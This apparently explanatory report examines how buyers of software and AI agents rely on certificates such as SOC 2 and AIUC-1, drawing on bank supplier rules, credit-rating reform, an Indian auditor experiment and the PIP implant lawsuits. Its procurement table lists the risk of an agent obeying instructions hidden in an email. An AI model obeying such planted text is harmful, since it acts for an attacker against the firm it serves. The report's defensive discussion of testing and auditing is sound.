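Expertise has not always been enough to protect buyers. Ticketmaster and AT&T were among the companies that lost data through their Snowflake accounts, and the Justice Department approved GCC High without learning that Microsoft used engineers based in China. A large organisation can employ the right expert without involving them in the decision.

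Small deployers have less protection. A rural clinic may get the model as part of its patient-record software and never sign a contract with the developer. The software company might advertise the developer's certificate, although no auditor has examined its instructions to the model or how its software copies notes into patients' records. The clinic could still have a nurse compare 50 draft notes with what patients said. But if one note in 1,000 has a serious error, a sample of 50 would include one only about 5% of the time, so the clinic should not stop reading the notes just because the nurse found no serious errors.

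## Rules and audit designs meant to keep buyers checking

Bank regulators let banks use suppliers' certificates but expect them to keep checking, whereas a clinic that buys a certified model can decide for itself how much to check. Other remedies include changing who pays the auditor, letting injured people sue the certifier, and grading the badge to show buyers how thorough the assessment was. The best experiment on any of these remedies concerned factory pollution in India, so it provides only indirect evidence about software.

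### What EU banks must check before relying on a report

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps to coordinate bank supervision in the EU, issued guidelines on outsourcing in 2019. They let a bank use certificates and audit reports that its supplier provides. But if the supplier performs a critical or important function, such as running the bank's payment system, the bank should not rely on these documents alone over time. It should use them only if it:

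- is satisfied with the audit plan
- makes sure the audit covers the systems and main controls that the bank depends on
- assesses each report thoroughly and checks that it is not out of date
- makes sure future reports will cover the same systems and controls
- is satisfied that the auditor is competent, for example by re-performing some of the tests
- is satisfied that the auditor followed a recognised standard and tested whether the main controls worked in practice
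- has a contractual right to ask for a wider audit
- keeps a contractual right to audit the supplier itself

A SOC 2 Type 1 report would not be enough under these conditions because it covers only the design of the controls. Repeating a few tests would be a good defence against reports like those in the Delve allegations, since the bank would have to ask for the underlying evidence. The conditions would have helped less at Heartland, where the company being assessed had decided what the scans covered.

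The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that banks often pass these conditions on to their suppliers, even though the conditions are mainly the banks' own duties. A supplier can promise to hire a competent auditor, but a bank cannot learn from that promise whether the auditor examined the right data centre.

For software and cloud services, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. A 2024 regulation under DORA repeats nearly all of the EBA's conditions for critical functions, including the ban on relying solely on certificates, and makes them binding law. It also allows pooled audits, so if 20 banks share a $200,000 inspection of the same supplier, each pays $10,000 and learns more than it would from a certificate. European supervisors can examine suppliers they designate as critical. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon's,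 Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

The EBA is also replacing its own guidelines and opened a consultation on the new version (EBA, 2025). DLA Piper (2026) expected the final text by April 2026 but warned that it might be late. The timetable matters little for AI purchases because the draft excludes information and communication technology (Mondaq, *Third party risk management*).

There appears to be no study of whether these rules make banks check more. A bank could easily comply without checking more, by having an employee write "scope adequate" beside every report. A researcher could look for an effect by comparing how often banks and unregulated companies opened the same suppliers' audit reports before and after January 2025.

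### US regulators are loosening their guidance

US bank regulators ask for less. Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued with two other agencies in 2023, a bank "may consider" SOC reports and certificates, including whether their scope and results are relevant to the service it is buying and whether they suggest it should look more closely. If a supplier refuses to share information, regulators expect the bank to document the gap and consider other ways to reduce the risk, such as extra monitoring.

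The guidance also covers contracts. Banks typically assess whether a supplier's liability cap is in proportion to the loss the bank might suffer. A bank with little bargaining power should work out what risk remains and decide whether to accept it, and may do better by joining other banks to negotiate. Under this guidance, the food distributor would have compared its $600,000 cap with the possible $5 million loss before signing.

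In September 2026 the regulators proposed replacing this guidance. The table compares the proposal with the existing rules, based on Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

| | EU rules for critical technology services | US guidance of 2023 | US proposal of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Not binding | Not binding |
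| Use of outside assessments | Allowed under conditions, but not as the only evidence over time | Allowed; bank may consider whether the scope fits | Allowed; bank may also join a standard-setting body |
| Bank's right to audit the supplier | Required in the contract | Often in the contract | No list of contract terms to consider |
| List of suppliers | Required | Expected for all suppliers | Optional for many low-risk suppliers |

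Four federal regulators have proposed guidance on third-party risk management that is meant to end "check-the-box exercises" and let banks concentrate on serious risks. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about those risks. This could improve checking if banks now spend hours on their office-cleaning contractor that they could spend on their payment software. But a bank that wants to check less would also find that easier to justify. Banks would remain responsible for what their suppliers do on their behalf. Comments are due by December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

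In April 2026, US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the new version explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that buys a chatbot must therefore rely mainly on the general guidance on suppliers, which regulators are making less detailed.

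Small banks have the most trouble with this. In *Bulletin 2025-39* (2025), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked community banks about their difficulties with due diligence and contract terms. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports regulators' concern that the companies running banks' central systems sometimes give the banks little transparency. Requiring a bank to read the evidence is of little use if the supplier won't provide it.

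The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, favours a shared certificate. PYMNTS's *Reusable FinTech Certification Could Streamline Bank Due Diligence* (2026) describes a draft from July for a voluntary body that would standardise parts of the checking, so that many banks could reuse one assessment. Suppliers could spread the cost across their customers. Jaeger's *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (2026) reports that the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, a voluntary organisation with a similar aim, launched in November.

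Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, calls the FDIC's certification plan valuable but objects that it cannot cover risks that arise only when two particular companies work together. For instance, a certifier could confirm that a lending app calculates interest correctly, but not that a particular bank sends it the right customer data. This objection is a good reason to limit what the certificate replaces, but it doesn't justify rejecting the certificate. The FDIC's draft refers to standardising only portions of the work.

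### What replaced credit ratings

Financial regulators had already tried to make companies rely less on one kind of badge, the credit rating. This is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the borrower or issuer usually pays for it. Before the 2008 crisis, US rules used ratings to determine which bonds a bank could buy and how much capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) an insurer needed. Many mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from people's mortgage payments, had top ratings and then lost much of their value.

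Section 939A of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and find other standards. Under the OCC's replacement, which took effect in 2013, a national bank can treat a bond as "investment grade" if the bank itself determines that the issuer has adequate capacity to repay. The bank may still consider a rating, but it can no longer rely on the rating alone. The EBA's later conditions for certificates take the same approach.

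In a separate reform that began in 2009, state insurance regulators stopped using ratings for mortgage-backed securities and hired outside firms, first PIMCO and then also BlackRock, to estimate the losses on each security. The regulators' association chose the firms, so issuers could no longer shop around for a generous opinion.

Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, found that insurers needed about $3.7 billion of capital for these mortgage-backed securities in 2012, compared with about $19.4 billion under the old system, mainly because the new formula counted expected losses but largely ignored the chance of worse ones. An insurer that expected to get $60 back on a $100 bond, and carried it in its accounts at $60, needed very little capital even if there was a fair chance that it would get only $40. In a later paper with Saidi, they found that after the reform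 insurers were much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage-backed securities than other downgraded bonds.

When the rule dropped the ratings, the insurers did not have to replace them with their own analysis. They got a different outside opinion and, because of the formula, a weaker safety requirement. The study doesn't show that banks under the OCC's rule behaved the same way, since those banks have to make the judgement themselves. A ban on relying solely on a badge could similarly lead AI buyers to collect a second certificate instead of running a test.

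### An experiment on who pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tests an alternative to letting companies choose and pay their own assessors, as software suppliers do. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator.

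The researchers took 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years. The others continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system made several changes together:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit
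- independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories to repeat the measurements, which is called a back-check
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but back-checks put the true share at 59%. Suspiciously many reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors often made up a passing figure.

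Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when they had been randomly assigned. The improvement therefore probably came from different incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions themselves after the two years, pollution in these factories was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest average reduction compared with how widely factories' emissions vary. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator once the reports were accurate. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

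Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have produced independent but lazy auditors. If the back-checks caused most of the effect, a certification scheme could keep its present payment system and just retest more.

Back-checks would be much easier to introduce for SOC 2 than a central pool. In the earlier peer-review example, a reviewer had only a 14% chance of finding any of the 25 bad reports among a firm's 500. If an independent team instead retested one report in five, the chance of missing all 25 would be about

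0.80^25 ≈ 0.4%

At $3,000 each, 100 retests would cost $300,000, or $600 for each of the 500 reports. The team would have to ask the supplier for new evidence, because rereading a well-written report might not show that it is false.

For AI agents, a second laboratory could run a new set of attacks on the same version of the agent and compare the failure rate with the certified rate. This is closer to remeasuring a chimney than most security audits are. It would also address the complaint that AIUC both writes and runs the tests. A back-check of a company's safety culture would depend much more on the checker's judgement.

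Some labelling schemes for consumer devices already provide for checks after a label is awarded. *IoT labels' impact on security and privacy concerns*, by Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb, reports that Finland reviews labelled devices every two years and that Germany can test them at any time. It also notes that US government auditors once tested the Energy Star label by submitting fake products, and got certification for a "gas-powered alarm clock". A badge scheme could, at little cost, regularly send its own assessors a supplier with planted faults and publish how often they miss them.

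There are two obstacles to copying Gujarat's audit scheme for software. Factories had to take part, but a software supplier that dislikes its assigned SOC 2 auditor can switch to another badge unless buyers insist on the scheme. The accurate reports in Gujarat also went to a regulator that could punish a factory, whereas a software supplier has little reason to improve if the buyer files an accurate report unread.

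### Suing a certifier that somebody else hired

Another way to make certifiers careful is to let people who rely on their certifications sue them. The banks' suit against Trustwave ended before any court ruled on this kind of liability, but courts did rule on it in the litigation over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. EU law allowed it to sell them only after an approved body had certified its quality system, so it hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and did not examine its business records or test the implants. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt. TÜV was then one of the few parties with money to pay the women who had received the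 implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or inspect business records. But a certifier with evidence that a product might break the rules had to take all the steps needed to find out. The court left national law to determine when patients could claim compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV breached its duties.

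Later rulings were better for patients. In 2020 the same German court held that the certification rules protect patients, so a certifier that negligently breaks them can be liable to people it never dealt with. In 2021, in a case involving some 2,700 women, the Paris Court of Appeal ruled that TÜV had been negligent and was liable to some of them. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it, and litigation continued.

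These cases suggest that a claimant who has no contract with the certifier generally needs to show that the certifier had a duty meant to protect people like them, that it breached that duty, and that proper work would have prevented the harm. A company that buys an AI agent will often be unable to show the duty, because SOC 2, ISO 27001 and AIUC-1 are voluntary and usually no law obliges the certifier to protect the buyer. The buyer's loss is also usually financial, whereas the women in the PIP cases had suffered physical harm.

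US law gives buyers a narrower route to holding an auditor liable. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor is generally liable for negligence only to its client, but that people the auditor intended to influence can sue over a negligent misstatement if they relied on it. The intended users listed in a SOC 2 report often include the supplier's customers. A customer that read the report and chose the supplier because of a careless statement in it may therefore have a case, but one that saw only the logo would struggle to prove that it relied on anything the auditor wrote. Other states' rules differ, and some are stricter.

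There appears to be no study of whether liability makes certifiers more accurate. The PIP scandal did influence the rules, and the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation now requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The equivalent for an AI certificate would be to test the live agent on a day the supplier did not choose.

### Do buyers understand graded labels?

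Graded badges, such as the proposed AI Assurance Levels, help only if buyers can tell the levels apart. Chiang and colleagues examined this in an online experiment with 179 US adults. Participants read about a government label for smart home devices and saw a picture of a smart speaker, with or without the label. In some versions manufacturers assessed their own devices, and in others an outside laboratory audited them. One programme had two levels and required an audit only for the higher one.

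The label made people less worried. More than 75% of those who saw an unlabelled speaker were at least somewhat concerned about its security, compared with fewer than 45% of those who saw a labelled one. But there was no significant difference between self-assessment and an outside audit, or between one level and two.

The experiment was too small to conclude that people ignore audits. Each version had only about 26 participants. The estimated effect of an audit on security concern was −0.04, with a standard error of 0.29, on a scale where the label itself had an effect of −1.40. The 95% confidence interval is roughly

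−0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.29, or −0.61 to 0.53

An audit could have cut the odds of greater concern by almost half or raised them by about 70%. Other experiments may find a useful effect within that range.

The evidence on comprehension is also limited. About two thirds of participants called the label at least somewhat easy to understand, but nobody tested whether they had understood it. People who saw the higher of the two levels found the label harder to understand than people who saw the lower one. Somebody who sees "Level 2" has to know how many levels there are and whether a higher number is better.

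Chiang and colleagues sensibly conclude that if a self-assessment reassures people as much as an audit does, the scheme should require the audit, because otherwise it reassures people more than it should. They also cite Caven and colleagues, who found that a US security label affected purchases only among people with some background in cybersecurity. This finding and the larger time savings for Cyber Essentials Plus suggest that professional buyers may be better than shoppers at telling assurance levels apart, though nobody appears to have tested this with AI certificates.

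### A procurement record for an AI purchase

The record below is new and untested. It draws on the rules and cases described so far, and extends the PCI record of who meets which requirement by adding an end date, a tester and the party that bears the loss. The example uses an invented heating-repair firm with 40 staff, which pays $24,000 a year for an AI agent that answers customers' emails and orders spare parts. The contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees.

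| Risk | Covered by which certificate | Until when | Tested by whom | Loss borne by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's staff misuse customers' data | SOC 2 Type 2 | Audit period ended September 30, 2026; ask for the next report | Supplier's auditor | Supplier up to $24,000 if it broke a security promise; the firm bears the rest |
| Supplier's cloud host fails | None; SOC 2 report carves it out | Ask for the host's report each year | Host's auditor; nobody at the firm | Mostly the firm |
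| Agent obeys instructions hidden in an email | AIUC-1, but without the ordering tool | June 2027, or the next change of model or tools | AIUC in general; office manager with the ordering tool | The firm |
| Agent orders the wrong parts | None | Next change of model, instructions or spending limit | Office manager, on 100 past orders | The firm, up to a $2,000 daily limit |
| Former employee can still log in | None; customer-side control | Next monthly check | Office manager | The firm |
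| Agent's text infringes copyright | None; contract has an indemnity | End of contract, or when the firm breaks a condition | Nobody | Supplier, if the firm meets the conditions |

"None" and "nobody" are the most useful entries because they show the firm where to spend its time. It might decide the cloud host's auditor is good enough, but somebody must test the ordering tool before it goes live. The firm could also remove a row by changing a setting, as Snowflake did for many customers when it made multi-factor authentication the default.

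Some of the end dates are set by events rather than the calendar, so the contract should require the supplier to announce changes that affect the tests. The firm also needs a reminder for changes it makes itself.

**Cost to small buyers.** Suppose the office manager spends 14 hours a year reading the reports, running the tests and updating the record, at $60 an hour, and a lawyer spends two hours on the contract at $400 an hour. The total is $1,640, or about 7% of the agent's annual price. If the work catches 30% of defects and a defect costs $40,000, it pays for itself when the chance of a defect is above

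$1,640 / (0.30 × $40,000) ≈ 14%

That is a high threshold. If a tool's worst failure would cost $4,000, the full record is never worth completing, because it would save only $1,200 even if a defect were certain. A firm that completed the record for each of 30 software suppliers would spend $49,200 a year.

Most small buyers should therefore keep the full record for tools that can spend money, expose sensitive data or injure someone. For other tools, they could write down only the largest plausible loss, who would bear it, and which limit would prevent it. That might take half an hour and would often lead to the cheapest remedy, a lower spending limit.

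A trade association or one of the new standard-setting bodies could fill in the certificate and end-date columns once for all its members. This would save members work, but buyers might treat a nearly complete form as another badge and file it without reading it. The shared version should therefore leave the tester entry blank for any test the buyer has to run. Researchers could test whether the record helps by giving it to a random half of a group of small firms buying the same agent, then comparing how many firms in each half find a fault planted in the ordering tool.
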